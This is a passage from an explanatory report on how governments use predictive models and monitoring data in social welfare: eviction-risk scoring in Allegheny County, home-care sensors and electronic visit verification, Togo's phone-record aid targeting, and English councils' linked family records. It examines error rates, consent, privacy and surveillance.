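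The second factor is the same for every group, so only the first affects their relative chances. Using shelter counts from a large North American city, Moon and Guha compared refugee claimants with everyone else. If there were places for 5% of people, 5.5% of claimants would get one, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. An official may see a gap of about one percentage point, but a non-claimant sees that claimants have a 26% better chance. Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults would cut that advantage to 13%. It would also take places from families, and whether that is fair depends on who needs them more. A lottery would give everyone the same chance but ignore need.

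### Finding tenants before they lose their homes

Rental assistance can keep people out of shelters, but Allegheny County gave it to tenants who phoned for help, waited their turn and could document their case. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) found that about 75 people in each group of tenants facing eviction became homeless within a year. About 50 of them had never applied for assistance, so they could not have been helped through a queue or by a sympathetic caseworker.

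The researchers linked eviction cases to records of health care, benefits, housing and child welfare, and built about 7,000 variables from them. Their model picked the 100 tenants most likely to use homeless services within 12 months, since the county could help 100 a month. On average, about 20 of them did. Choosing the tenants who had been homeless most recently would have found 15, compared with 3 for an approximation of the existing queue and 2 for random choice. The paper reports a gain of about 20% over the best simple rule, though these rounded averages suggest more. A county without linked records could still find about three-quarters as many of these tenants if it sorted them by the date they were last homeless.

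A test on new cases gave a similar result. In September 2022 the team listed 100 people without influencing the county's decisions. Over the next year 22 of them used homeless services, and 17 of those 22 had neither sought nor received rental help. The other 78 were false positives, but a false positive here means offering rent money to someone who is facing eviction anyway.

About half of the people who become homeless have never been homeless before, and the model is much worse at identifying them. It found 4% of them, compared with 55% of those with a history of homelessness. In one group the researchers checked, over 80% of tenants receiving rental assistance had never been homeless. If the county gave all its money to the 100 people the model ranked highest, most tenants with no history of homelessness would probably get none.

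Rent money also won't necessarily help people at high risk. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services, says in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention* that people at very high risk probably need more than money, while financial aid alone often keeps families with children from becoming homeless. The best list might therefore put some medium-risk families above the highest scorers. The researchers planned a randomised trial to measure the benefit. The county has since reported that many people helped in a pilot are still housed, but without a comparison group this doesn't show that the money kept them housed. Los Angeles County is running a randomised trial of its own prevention programme, and LAist reports that the trial is due to finish in 2027.

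To reach tenants who never call, Allegheny is publicizing its help through services they already use, including child-welfare workers who know the family. Some parents may not hear about the help any other way, but the agency telling them about it can also investigate them.

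## Home care: activity sensors and location tracking

Home care helps people who are old, ill or disabled to wash, dress and eat without moving into an institution. Some English councils put sensors in people's homes to see how they are coping. US law requires electronic checks that care workers paid by Medicaid turned up. These devices create new data, sometimes around the clock and in people's bedrooms, whereas the welfare, child-protection and housing scores described so far mostly reused records that agencies already held.

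### From a door sensor to an alert

A typical kit includes motion detectors, contact sensors on the front door and fridge, a pressure mat for the bed or a favourite chair, and a smart plug that registers when someone boils the kettle. Each device records little more than the time of an event. Software collects these events for a while to establish the resident's usual daily pattern, then compares each new day with it. Staff or relatives can also set fixed rules, such as an alert if the front door opens after midnight.

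People then have to interpret the changes that sensors record. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (2025), an evaluation of three English councils, gives some common interpretations. More trips to the bathroom may indicate a urinary infection, and eating less may indicate illness or low mood. The councils used sensors to assess how much care someone needed, track recovery for about six weeks after a hospital stay, or watch for long-term decline. One council had to extend its service beyond people leaving hospital because its installers often could not fit the sensors early enough to record a baseline.

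Someone also has to choose how unusual a day must be to trigger an alert. Hine, Nilforooshan and Barnaghi (2022), in *Ethical considerations in design and implementation of home-based smart care for dementia*, discuss this choice for TIHM, an English monitoring system that served more than 600 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment during the pandemic. Its software for detecting infections had few confirmed cases to learn from, and too many alerts could lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

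Suppose a system monitors 600 people who each get one urinary infection a year, so about 1.6 infections begin on an average day. If the software catches 80% of them and raises a false alert on 1% of each person's other days, it produces about 1.3 correct alerts and 6 false ones a day, a false discovery rate of about 82%. In TIHM, a clinical team reviewed the alerts, and staff suggested a GP visit for a possible infection. An alert did not automatically lead to a prescription. Setting separate thresholds for each person's physiological readings also cut the number of alerts to a manageable level.

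### Mistaking a visitor for the resident

A woman of 84 lives alone with a motion sensor in her bathroom. It registers an average of 8 visits a day, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the software raises an alert when the count is more than two standard deviations above average:

8 + (2 × 1.5) = 11.

A woman's daughter comes to stay and uses the bathroom five times a day. The daily count rises to 13, and the system reports a possible urinary infection. The count is correct, but the system has attributed the daughter's visits to her mother.

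If the daughter stays for a month and the software keeps updating its baseline, it will treat 13 visits as normal. When she leaves, the count drops back to 8, and her mother appears to be drinking less or struggling to get out of her chair. Visitors can also hide a real problem. If a care worker opens the fridge three times a day, kitchen activity may look normal after the resident has stopped eating, which produces a false negative.

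When a sensor's battery dies, the missing data can look like a resident who has not moved all morning. In the three councils' areas, sensors fell off walls, batteries ran out and thick cottage walls blocked the signal. One home-care worker could put a fallen sensor back up but did not know whether it was pointing the right way. Some installers watched for devices that had gone offline, which helps to distinguish a faulty sensor from a resident's fall but does not identify a working sensor that points the wrong way.

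One council, which the evaluation calls Riverbourne, used equipment that could not tell people apart, so it mostly gave the equipment to people living alone. Another system reported activity for the whole household. Bed and chair mats can sometimes single out one person if nobody else sits in the chair.

### What the English evaluation found

Between August 2024 and April 2025, the researchers interviewed 51 staff and other professionals, three service users, and 16 relatives or other unpaid carers. Few service users took part, mostly because the people being monitored lacked the capacity to agree to an interview. Care staff chose whom to approach, and everyone interviewed was using sensors or caring for someone who was. The evaluation is therefore much better evidence about how a sensor service is run than about what it is like to live with the sensors.

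Many interviewees valued the sensors, saying they helped them find people sooner after a fall and notice when someone with dementia had gone outside. One family said the sensors allowed a man who refused all home help to keep living alone despite rapidly worsening dementia. One parent took graphs of a son's broken nights to his specialist, who investigated possible sleep apnoea. Many relatives checked an app in place of some phone calls and visits, though they still had to act on what it showed.

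Seeing more also gave relatives more to worry about. One son noticed that his mother's front door had been open for three or four minutes and rang to ask why. She had been watching people pass, and he told her not to do it again. He thought she was lonely, a problem that a door sensor cannot address.

Staff used the data to settle disagreements about care. A home-care company asked for more paid hours because a client regularly stayed up until 2 a.m., but the sensors indicated that the client was in bed by 11 p.m. The council had good reason to check, since the company would have received more money. In another case, relatives who were worried about a grandmother's wandering felt that social care staff had "prioritized the data over other things". One practitioner said they would feel very insecure asking a funding panel for expensive care without sensor data. If panels come to expect such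 data, people who refuse sensors may find it harder to prove they need care.

Some residents thought the devices were cameras or found them too intrusive, and services had to remove them. Practitioners also said that sensors worsened anxiety and paranoia in some people, particularly users of mental-health services. The evaluation does not report how many people this affected. Care workers were uneasy because staff sometimes compared care workers' visit logs with the sensor data. These comparisons exposed some poor care, but they were a secondary use of equipment installed to look after the client.

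The researchers could not establish whether sensors saved money or improved health. They had planned a full economic analysis, but the councils did not routinely record quality of life, and other organisations held most of the health data. A survey in one council began with 18 people and ended with 12, and its results were too few and too inconsistent to support a conclusion.

In another council, care for people with sensors initially cost an average of £1,063 a week, compared with £380 for those without. When the researchers compared people of similar age, diagnosis and background, the gap narrowed to about £280. They suspected that sensors went to people with more complex needs that the records did not capture. The comparison therefore doesn't show that sensors either raise or reduce costs. RAND's *Home sensor technology in social care reform* (2026), a summary of the evaluation, concludes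 that the benefits are real but uneven and that sensors do not suit some people, especially those with nobody to respond to an alert.

### Consent when capacity comes and goes

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions for adults who may be unable to make them. The law presumes that an adult has mental capacity unless there is evidence otherwise. Capacity means being able to understand and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and to communicate that decision, at the time it has to be made. A woman with dementia may therefore be able to decide about a door sensor but not about selling her house. She may also be able to decide in the morning but not in the evening, in which case staff should ask her in the morning.

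If she cannot make the decision even with help, someone she has appointed under a health and welfare power of attorney, or a court-appointed deputy, may make it for her. Otherwise the decision usually falls to whoever is arranging the care, such as a social worker, who should consult her family. Whoever decides must act in her best interests and consider less restrictive options. Being next of kin does not by itself allow her daughter to consent for her.

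TIHM followed the Act when recruiting people, and asked each person with dementia to nominate an unpaid carer, who was also invited to join. Hine and colleagues describe the carer's role as practical support, so the nomination should not be taken to give the carer power to decide. They think it may be reasonable to assume that consent continues as capacity declines, but that apparent dissent may mean the monitoring should stop. Trouble with tasks such as taking physiological readings would be one sign of dissent.

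That safeguard works less well for passive sensors, which need no action from the resident and which people tend to forget. More noticeable sensors would remind people of what they agreed to, but could also make them feel watched. In the English councils, some residents or other people in the home unplugged the hub or took sensors down, and relatives or technicians put them back. A resident who unplugs the hub may want the socket for a radio, or may be refusing to be monitored in the only way she still can, so someone should find out why before reconnecting it.

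One family told a grandmother with dementia that her sensors were property alarms, because they thought the real explanation would confuse and frustrate her. This may have been kind, but she could not agree to monitoring that nobody had explained to her. If she lacked capacity, the monitoring needed a best-interests decision even though she did not object. Another relative added cameras and said the resident "would be mortified if she knew", although the family had told her about them.

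Other people in the home also have privacy interests. A husband's movements may appear in his wife's activity record, and her consent does not cover him. Hine and colleagues discuss federated learning, which processes the raw data at home and sends out only combined results to improve the software. This keeps details from outsiders but does not give household members privacy from one another. It also does not help a visiting care worker whom nobody has told about the sensors.

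English councils were still unsure about many of these points in August 2026, according to *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a charity that advises the sector. Lacey drew on six discussions with suppliers and other organisations and an event attended by 54 people, and says this was not formal research. Consent was the most prominent theme. Councils differed on when to ask for it and when to rely on another lawful basis, such as their public duties. Participants doubted that consent meant much where people depended on the service or did not understand what the software was doing.

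Participants also worried about software that interprets events as well as recording them. Much of this concern was about AI note-taking, but the distinction is just as useful for sensors. If a sensor records no movement in the kitchen after noon, "she is not eating" is an inference that a worker should check by asking her or looking in the fridge. Participants wanted clearer guidance on cameras installed by families and on whether to use AI at all in assessing capacity. Some had noticed that people accept monitoring more readily once they need a lot of care, which limits its use for prevention.

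### Electronic visit verification in the United States

Many Americans with disabilities rely on Medicaid to pay for a worker who helps them dress, use the toilet and go out. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required states to check these visits through electronic visit verification (EVV). The system must record the type of service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the place, and the times it began and ended. States that do not comply lose up to one percentage point of the federal contribution to the cost. The deadline was January 2020 for personal care and January 2023 for skilled home health care, with possible one-year extensions.

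The Act also directs states to consult providers to make sure the system is "minimally burdensome", according to ANCOR's *Cures Act language with EVV Delay Provision July 2018* (2018). Nothing in the Act is supposed to limit a client's choice of caregiver or impede the delivery of care. Visits by live-in caregivers are exempt, according to NASDDDS's *CMS Guidance Addresses Significant EVV Questions*.

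The law requires a record of the location but does not require GPS. A worker can call from the client's landline, which confirms that somebody is in the house, or enter a code from a small device kept there. *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019), by MACPAC, a body that advises Congress on Medicaid, compares these options with GPS and biometrics. A GPS app can verify visits that begin or end outside the home, but it records coordinates. Biometric checks compare a voice, face, fingerprint or iris with a stored sample, so a colleague cannot easily clock in for an absent worker, but they may fail to recognise a client whose disability affects her speech.

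Federal guidance says that states need to record only where a visit starts and ends and don't have to track the client in between. But the advocate Nicole Jorwic told Disability Scoop that most of the state systems under contract in 2019 used GPS.

### Flagging visits away from home

Many states draw a geofence, a virtual boundary around each approved address, and check whether the worker clocks in and out inside it. In Nebraska the radius is a quarter of a mile in urban areas and half a mile in rural ones, according to Nebraska DHHS's *EVV Personal Care Services August 14, 2024 FAQ* (2024). A client and worker can choose a different location before a visit begins but not once it is under way, and the state repeatedly advises "proper planning". If a client in Omaha and her worker decide over lunch to end the shift at a cinema two miles away, the clock-out will not match the schedule, although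 the visit was real.

Wyoming is more flexible. A worker who clocks in or out half a mile or more from an approved address must select a reason, and clients may register any number of extra addresses. The Wyoming Department of Health says that it collects one coordinate at each end of a visit, does not track movements in between and does not stop anyone from going out. This is a fair answer to the fear of continuous tracking, but coordinates collected over months can still reveal a client's routine, such as a visit to the same clinic every Tuesday.

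The Arkansas Department of Human Services lists a check-in outside the boundary as a "critical" exception, the same level as a duplicate visit or an ineligible worker. Data & Society's *When Verification is Also Surveillance* (2018) argues that such rules treat staying near home as normal. If a disabled woman goes out constantly, much of her life is recorded as exceptions that somebody has to explain, even though Medicaid home care is partly meant to make that life possible.

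### What workers and clients reported

Miller, Breslin and Chapman (2021), in *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*, interviewed 12 clients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas. They recruited partly through disability groups and unions, some of which had opposed EVV, so the sample may overrepresent unhappy users. The interviews can show what problems occurred, but not how common they were.

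All 20 reported technical or operational problems. GPS sometimes placed a visit at the building next door, and one client said location errors delayed workers' pay by one to three weeks. Such delays are serious in a job whose national median wage was about $13 an hour in 2020. Some clients who needed the toilet when their worker arrived had to wait for the worker to log in. One worker who was legally blind and deaf in one ear lost her job because she could not use the system properly, and her client said officials never tried to find an alternative.

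Some of the dangers were physical. A client whose attacker was still stalking her could no longer use a post-office box as her address. A worker living in a shelter for victims of domestic violence quit because she did not want a location app on her phone. Several people did not know whether GPS was tracking them. Some clients had to give their Social Security numbers to log hours, including one who had to enter hers on a website she said was unencrypted.

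EVV also removed flexibility that had depended on inaccurate timesheets. With paper timesheets, a worker could write that she left at 4:00 when she had stayed until 4:15 to finish cleaning the fridge, or arrive an hour late because her client was still at church. Nobody was cheating, but an auditor could reasonably object to such entries. Some interviewees welcomed the more accurate records and thought the system encouraged workers to arrive on time for older clients who could not supervise them.

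For *Electronic Visit Verification*, Mateescu interviewed twenty workers and clients and found that monitoring workers through electronic visit verification (EVV) indirectly tracked clients. People felt under suspicion, which discouraged them from going about their lives. Mateescu's *Working against the Clock* (2024) adds that EVV constrained clients' daily movements and left detailed data trails about their habits. Neither set of interviews shows how many clients stopped going out because of EVV.

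### Fraud and the missing evidence of savings

The government had a real problem to address, because a worker can bill for a visit that never happened. A client with dementia may be unable to report the missed visit or may go without a meal because of it. MACPAC reports that Medicaid spending on personal care rose from $10.9 billion in 2012 to $13.3 billion in 2015, when personal care accounted for 12% of the cases that state Medicaid fraud units investigated. Records of missed visits can also help a case manager arrange a replacement.

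The savings figures are mostly forecasts or early estimates. The Congressional Budget Office expected EVV to save $290 million over ten years, an average of $29 million a year. That is about 0.2% of 2015 spending on personal care, although the office's estimates normally count only the federal budget. Texas estimated savings of 3% to 5%. In South Carolina, the company that supplied the system put savings at 10% at first and 6% to 7% later, but part of the savings came from paying for time in smaller units, and the company had an interest in a high figure.

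Electronic visit verification (EVV) cannot confirm what happens during a visit. Ohio found a case in which a worker stayed clocked in until the end of the shift after the client had ended the visit. Lower spending does not prove that fraud has fallen, because a state also saves money when a faulty record stops it from paying for genuine care.

States are now enforcing the checks more strictly. Since April 2026, Missouri has refused claims without a matching visit record, and Ohio, North Carolina and Texas have similar rules, according to Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association's *Medicaid and Electronic Visit Verification* (2026). In these slides, a speaker for a national association of care providers calls for an official study of whether EVV has saved any money. Although providers have an interest in lighter rules, this question should have been answered after ten years.

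The federal Medicaid agency has also encouraged Maine to look for providers with an unusually high number of visits entered or corrected by hand. This uses the records to profile providers, with manual entries as a proxy for fraud. Dishonest providers may well have many such entries, but an honest provider may too if its clients live where phones have no signal or if the software cannot recognise their voices.

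## Togo: choosing aid recipients from mobile-phone records

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not cover income. The programme first paid informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, using the occupations listed in the voter roll. In November the government extended it to poor rural areas, where occupations varied too little to pick out the poorest, and used mobile-phone records to estimate how poor each person was. GiveDirectly, an American cash-aid charity, funded this phase, which had paid about $10 million to 138,531 people by August 2021, according to *Novissi Togo* (Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues, 2023), a case study by the government and the World Bank.

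### From phone records to a payment

University researchers first ranked Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative districts, by estimated wealth. Software trained on household surveys estimated the wealth of each 2.4-kilometre-wide square from features such as metal roofs and good roads in satellite images. The researchers then averaged the estimates in each canton, giving more weight to squares with more people. The government chose the poorest 100 cantons and later added the next 100.

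Togo's two phone operators then supplied metadata on calls and mobile-money payments, but not what people said. Each call record contains both phone numbers, the time, the length and the mast that carried the call. Mobile-money payments are made from an account tied to a phone number, and each payment record contains the sender, recipient, time, amount and type of transaction. The researchers used these records to calculate about 1,000 measures for each subscriber, such as the number of contacts, the average mobile-money balance and the share of calls made in each part of the country.

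The label came from a phone survey in September 2020, in which 8,915 people answered questions for about 40 minutes and agreed to have their answers matched to their phone records. Because measuring a household's consumption takes too long by phone, the researchers asked about things like possessions and children, and used an earlier survey to convert the answers into estimated daily spending. This method is called a proxy means test, and it meant that the label was itself a prediction. The formula explained 48% of the variation in consumption across Togo, but a version built for rural areas explained only 17% of the variation there. The formula also relied on pre-pandemic data, so a family that had kept its motorbike but was skipping meals could look no poorer than before.

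As in Rotterdam, the software built decision trees one after another. It used them to estimate daily consumption for all 5.83 million subscribers, and about 750,000 phone numbers with estimates of $1.25 or less went on a list of potential recipients.

To apply, people dialled *855# on any mobile phone, gave their consent and entered their surname and two numbers from their voter card. The system checked the voter roll, the canton and the list. Those who passed received the first of five instalments almost immediately, about $15 for women and $12 for men. According to Lawson and colleagues, people who failed typically heard nothing and rang a hotline. The hotline staff probably could not have explained a low ranking, because the researchers did not give the government the scores.

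### How many of the poorest it missed

Exclusion error, or the false negative rate, is the share of people who should receive aid but do not. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) compares the phone method with the alternatives in two simulations. One used the 2020 phone survey to represent the rural programme, with the proxy means test as the measure of true poverty. The other used a 2018 and 2019 survey that measured consumption to represent a hypothetical national programme. In both, the programme could pay 29% of people, and the table gives the share of the poorest 29% that each method missed.

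| Method of choosing recipients | Rural programme | Imagined national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, Novissi's first rule | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers, the poorest occupation | 59% | 48% |
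| Index of household possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | not available | 40% |
| Proxy means test | not available | 37% |

Out of 1,000 rural subscribers, 290 would be the poorest, and the programme could pay 290 people. The phone method would reach about 136 of the poorest, compared with 113 if the programme chose by prefecture and 87 if it chose at random. The phone method's other 154 payments would go to people outside the poorest group, but most of them would probably be poor too, since 76% of those surveyed were estimated to consume less than $1.90 a day. Missing 154 of the poorest is therefore the more serious error.

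The paper's headline claim is that phone records reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with choosing by area. That range combines the two simulations, with reductions of 13% to 21% in the rural programme and 4% to 9% in the national one. In the national simulation, paying farm workers would have missed slightly fewer of the poorest than using phone records. GiveDirectly's *Five things we've learned using mobile data and AI/ML* (2025) describes the method as "4–21% more accurate", but a reduction in exclusion errors is not the same as an equal increase in accuracy.

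Togo could have used the proxy means test nationally if it had had a full social registry with up-to-date details of every household. The phone method made 35% more exclusion errors than that test. This comparison somewhat overstates the test's advantage, because the researchers built and checked its formula on the same survey, and such formulas become less accurate over time. The phone method also becomes less accurate. When the model or the records were about 18 months old, the share of payments reaching the poorest fell by 10% to 14%, which nearly eliminated the method's advantage over choosing by area.

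The government could also have split the rural budget of about $4 million equally among the 154,238 people who registered, giving each about $26. The researchers calculate that every targeting method, if well tuned, would do more good than an equal split. Their formula treats a dollar as worth eight times as much to a person who lives on half as much, so it strongly favours finding the poorest.

### People whom phone records miss

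All these error rates leave out people without phones. In 2018 and 2019, 71% of rural men in Togo owned a phone but only 33% of rural women did. In the evaluation, the scores did not make women systematically more likely than men to miss out. However, the test covered only heads of household whose homes had an active phone number, so it could not measure the larger disadvantage of having no phone.

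Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*, the research team's January 2021 account, suggests that people without a phone could buy a cheap SIM card and register on someone else's handset. This would have been little help to anyone who bought the card just to apply, because the model scored only numbers that had made a call or sent a text between March and September 2020. About 27% of the numbers that registered in November and December 2020 had not done so.

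Phone records are tied to SIM cards rather than people, and Lawson and colleagues report that people share 22% of SIM cards in Togo. A widow who puts her own card in her brother's phone builds up her own record, but if she uses his card, the model scores their calls together and may score her as if she were a busy trader. Many Togolese phones hold several cards, some rarely used. If a family registers the grandmother on a rarely used card, she may have no score. A trader who splits his calls between two cards could look poorer on each than he is.

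The application process excluded people as well. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to apply, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. Among the poorest people who registered successfully, the phone method picked out an estimated 61%. If the poorest voters applied and succeeded as often as everyone else, the share who were paid was about

0.40 × 0.72 × 0.61 ≈ 18%.

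The true share was probably lower, since this figure excludes the cards with no history. A perfect model would have raised the share to only 29%, so better publicity and easier registration could have helped at least as much as better predictions.

### Results in other countries

Togo may be a favourable case. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test in four countries. The correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in five Malawian cities and 0.20 among rural households in one Afghan province. The samples differed too much to rank the countries fairly. When the researchers looked only at rural people in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.37. Part of the national accuracy evidently comes from telling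 townspeople from villagers, which doesn't help a programme that pays only villagers.

The same study found that phone records predict possessions better than consumption, and are poor predictors of food security (0.17 at best) and income (0.03 at best). They may show who has been poor for years but not who lost a job last week, which is a serious weakness in an emergency. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar limitation in a randomised trial of Novissi. Surveys showed that the money improved recipients' food security and mental health, but estimates from their phone records did not detect similar gains.

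An earlier study in Afghanistan was more encouraging. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) found that phone records identified "ultra-poor" households nearly as accurately as survey measures of wealth and consumption, and that combining the two was the most accurate.

Pooling results from Togo, Malawi and Bangladesh, GiveDirectly found that phone records correctly ranked a person who needed aid above one who did not 61% to 72% of the time. The figure was 78% to 85% for proxy means tests, 55% to 66% for location alone, and 58% for selection by local leaders. The main argument for phone records is therefore their lower cost. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues estimate in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those with small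 budgets relative to the number of households to screen. In Malawi, GiveDirectly found 35% of recipients by phone and the rest in person, which halved the cost of enrolling each additional person compared with working entirely in person.

Speed is an argument for using phone records only if the system already exists. GiveDirectly, which promotes the method, says a new system takes 6 to 18 months to set up, compared with 4 to 6 months for its usual in-person programmes. An existing system can identify recipients within days or even seconds, so a country would need to build one before a flood or epidemic.

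### What subscribers agreed to

The 8,915 survey respondents consented before the researchers matched their answers to their phone records. Applicants consented when they dialled *855#, but by then the model had already scored them, and refusing meant giving up the money. Nobody asked the rest of the 5.83 million subscribers, most of whom never applied. The operators had collected the records to run their networks and bill customers, and made an exception to release them because of the pandemic. The pandemic is a reasonable defence for using the records this way in 2020, but a poor basis for a permanent system. Lawson and colleagues recommend considering ways to let people opt in and out.

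People also need some idea of what the records contain before they can agree to their use. In early interviews for *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), Kahn, Pere and colleagues found that some rural Togolese wrongly assumed the operators recorded what they said on the phone. The researchers used picture cards to explain the data, then asked 15 villagers about it. Eleven were mainly worried about people nearby seeing it. They feared that a wife might learn of a payment to a lover, a husband might take his wife's savings, or neighbours might envy a full account. The government seemed to them too far away to shame anyone. One 60-year-old man disagreed, saying that "he who has a phone has nowhere to hide".

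These interviews suggest that not everyone fears the state most, but the villagers often thought the interviewers worked for Novissi, which may have made them less critical of official uses. Ten of the 13 people who discussed specific uses doubted that the inferences would be accurate. One noted that the money in a person's account may belong to somebody else. South Africa's bank check has the same problem with deposits.

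### Why removing names is not enough

The researchers received phone numbers but no names or addresses, and replaced each number with a code before analysing the records. They kept the data on secure university servers. Neither the government nor GiveDirectly saw the call records or scores. But the government received the list of 750,000 numbers, which showed that the model had estimated that each number's user lived on $1.25 a day or less.

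People can be identified from coded phone records, which is called re-identification, because their movements are distinctive. Suppose someone knows that a teacher was at a distant market on Tuesday morning and at a clinic on Friday afternoon. If only one code made calls through the masts in both places at those times, it is probably hers, and the rest of her record shows whom she rings at night and where she sleeps. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (Kohli and Blumenstock, 2024) cites research showing that phone metadata can also reveal sexual orientation, religion and political preferences. Phone records track people wherever they use their phones, whereas GPS logs of home-care visits cover only a client's care hours.

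Differential privacy is a stronger protection. It adds calibrated random noise so that one person's data barely changes the output. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record. A method M is differentially private if, for any set of outputs S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The numbers ε and δ set the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values are stricter. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. An analyst could meet that standard when publishing how many phones left a flooded town by adding a random error with an average size of about ten, which hardly matters if the true count is 5,000. *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (2023) develops statistics with this kind of guarantee for epidemics, disasters and violence.

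Privacy is harder to protect when choosing individual recipients, because the decision about a person has to depend on that person's data. Kohli and Blumenstock used Togolese records to test how privacy protections would affect accuracy in a hypothetical national programme for which 29% of 4.95 million people were eligible. Standard differential privacy and a second common method, which makes each record look identical to several others, reduced accuracy by 4.7% to 9.7%. That would wrongly exclude another 115,000 to 240,000 poor people, or 8% to 17% of those eligible.

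Their alternative, targeted differential privacy, blurs the differences between similar people but preserves those between very different ones. At their preferred setting, it would exclude only about 2,000 more poor people than using the raw data. It protected well against attempts to single out one person's record, scoring 12.6% below standard differential privacy. It did much worse when an attacker tried to tell likely values in a record from unlikely ones, scoring about 7%, compared with 84% for the standard method. Novissi used neither method in 2020, and neither method hides anything from the operator that holds the original records.

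### The operators' hold on the programme

Togo's two operators, Togocom and Moov Africa, supplied the phone records used to calculate the scores, carried the applications, opened mobile-money accounts and delivered the payments. If either operator had withheld its data, its customers would have had no scores. The programme also brought the companies business, creating 170,278 new mobile-money accounts by January 2021. Subscribers had little bargaining power, since they could not get the aid without using one of the two companies.

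GiveDirectly now wants operators and governments to run the analysis themselves. The raw data stay on the operators' servers in the Democratic Republic of Congo and on government servers in Bangladesh. In Kenya, GiveDirectly is working with the operator Safaricom so that Safaricom processes the records in-house and GiveDirectly keeps a partial view of both the code and the model's performance. This means fewer outsiders handle the raw records, but a company that calculates the scores can learn which of its customers are poor. Lenders in Nigeria already use phone data to decide who gets a loan, so an operator could use poverty scores commercially unless its contract forbids it.

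## English councils: linked family records, AI note-takers and their suppliers

English councils have come to rely on software companies, much as Togo's aid programme depended on two phone operators. The companies help councils join the records they hold on families and, more recently, write up social workers' visits. A council can hold many records on one family, because it may run the family's child-protection team, own its flat and pay its housing benefit. The University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* cites a study that found 53 UK councils using predictive systems in child and family welfare.

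### One view of a family

Barking and Dagenham, in east London, agreed to buy a system called OneView in December 2018. The consultancy EY ran the project and a company called Xantura wrote the software. Researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, followed the council's staff between May and September 2020. The institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024) describes what they saw.

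The council had 49 agreements to share data with Xantura. The agreements covered 1,418 items from adult social care, children's social care, housing, education, and revenues and benefits, including ethnicity, hospital admissions, rent arrears and social workers' case notes. Departments filled in many of the items only for people with an open case, so nobody had an entry for all of them.

Council data scientists extracted the records from each department's system, which sometimes took months, and removed restricted details such as the addresses of domestic-violence refuges. Software then matched names, addresses and dates of birth to work out which records belonged to the same person and who lived together. It replaced the names with codes, and only the council held the key. Other software searched the case notes for keywords and assessed their tone to infer which risk factors were present.

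Social workers could read an automatically written summary of each case, and the system emailed alerts about people it predicted would need help. The early-help team received an alert only if the model estimated a more than 80% chance that a child would need statutory intervention, such as a child protection plan, within nine months. There also had to be a trigger, such as exclusion from school.

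Matching was unreliable in hostels and shared houses, where unrelated people have the same address, so a neighbour's history could have counted among a family's risks.

*Data Scores as Governance* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2018) reports that Bristol built its own system, which combined 35 datasets on about 54,000 families. Every young person in the database got a score from 0 to 100 for how closely they resembled confirmed victims of sexual exploitation. The model counted only facts that might raise the risk, such as missing school, so caseworkers had to account for protective ones, such as a devoted grandmother, themselves.

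Bristol's data team knew that some of its sources were poor. People under arrest, for example, often gave false names and dates of birth. The team gave more weight to reliable sources, but it could not correct the original records because other parts of the council owned them. One data scientist also worried that a high score might lead a worker to alert the police, and that the police contact would then raise the score.

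### What the councils did with the data, and who knew

OneView worked best for a simple task. During the pandemic, staff used it to list residents with particular risk factors and phone them to offer help. The council says this let it contact thousands of people weeks before central government and the health service sent their own lists. Staff could see why each person was on the list, and the worst result of a mistake was an unnecessary phone call.

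Most of the children's social workers the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed did not value the summaries or alerts. They could not see what had produced them and doubted their accuracy. The council paused the alerts in children's services in January 2020, and those in housing and adult care that April, because it lacked the capacity to deal with them.

Over a year, Bristol assigned 243 high-scoring cases to key workers, but it had not assessed whether this early help worked. Through scoring, the city also found more need than it could meet. A data scientist asked the city's ethics board how to choose ten people from a list of 100, and what the city owed the other 90.

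Bristol did not ask families for consent, relying instead on its legal duties to protect children and support families. It also had not consulted the people who used its services. One manager seldom said "predictive analytics" because the word "predictive" made people uncomfortable, and spoke of "targeted interventions" instead. Families who hear only "targeted interventions" are unlikely to realise that their children have scores.

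Barking and Dagenham's chief executive wrote in 2024 that frontline officers at its community hubs can see core information about residents who consent when they make contact. This gives residents some control over what an officer sees, but the council presumably has to match their records beforehand. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, sent more than 2,000 freedom-of-information requests and concluded that councils often used such tools without residents' knowledge, according to Kelly's *Invasive Council Algorithms “Discriminating Against Britain’s Poor”*. The data behind the pandemic version of OneView reportedly covered people's sex lives, anger problems and dangerous dogs.

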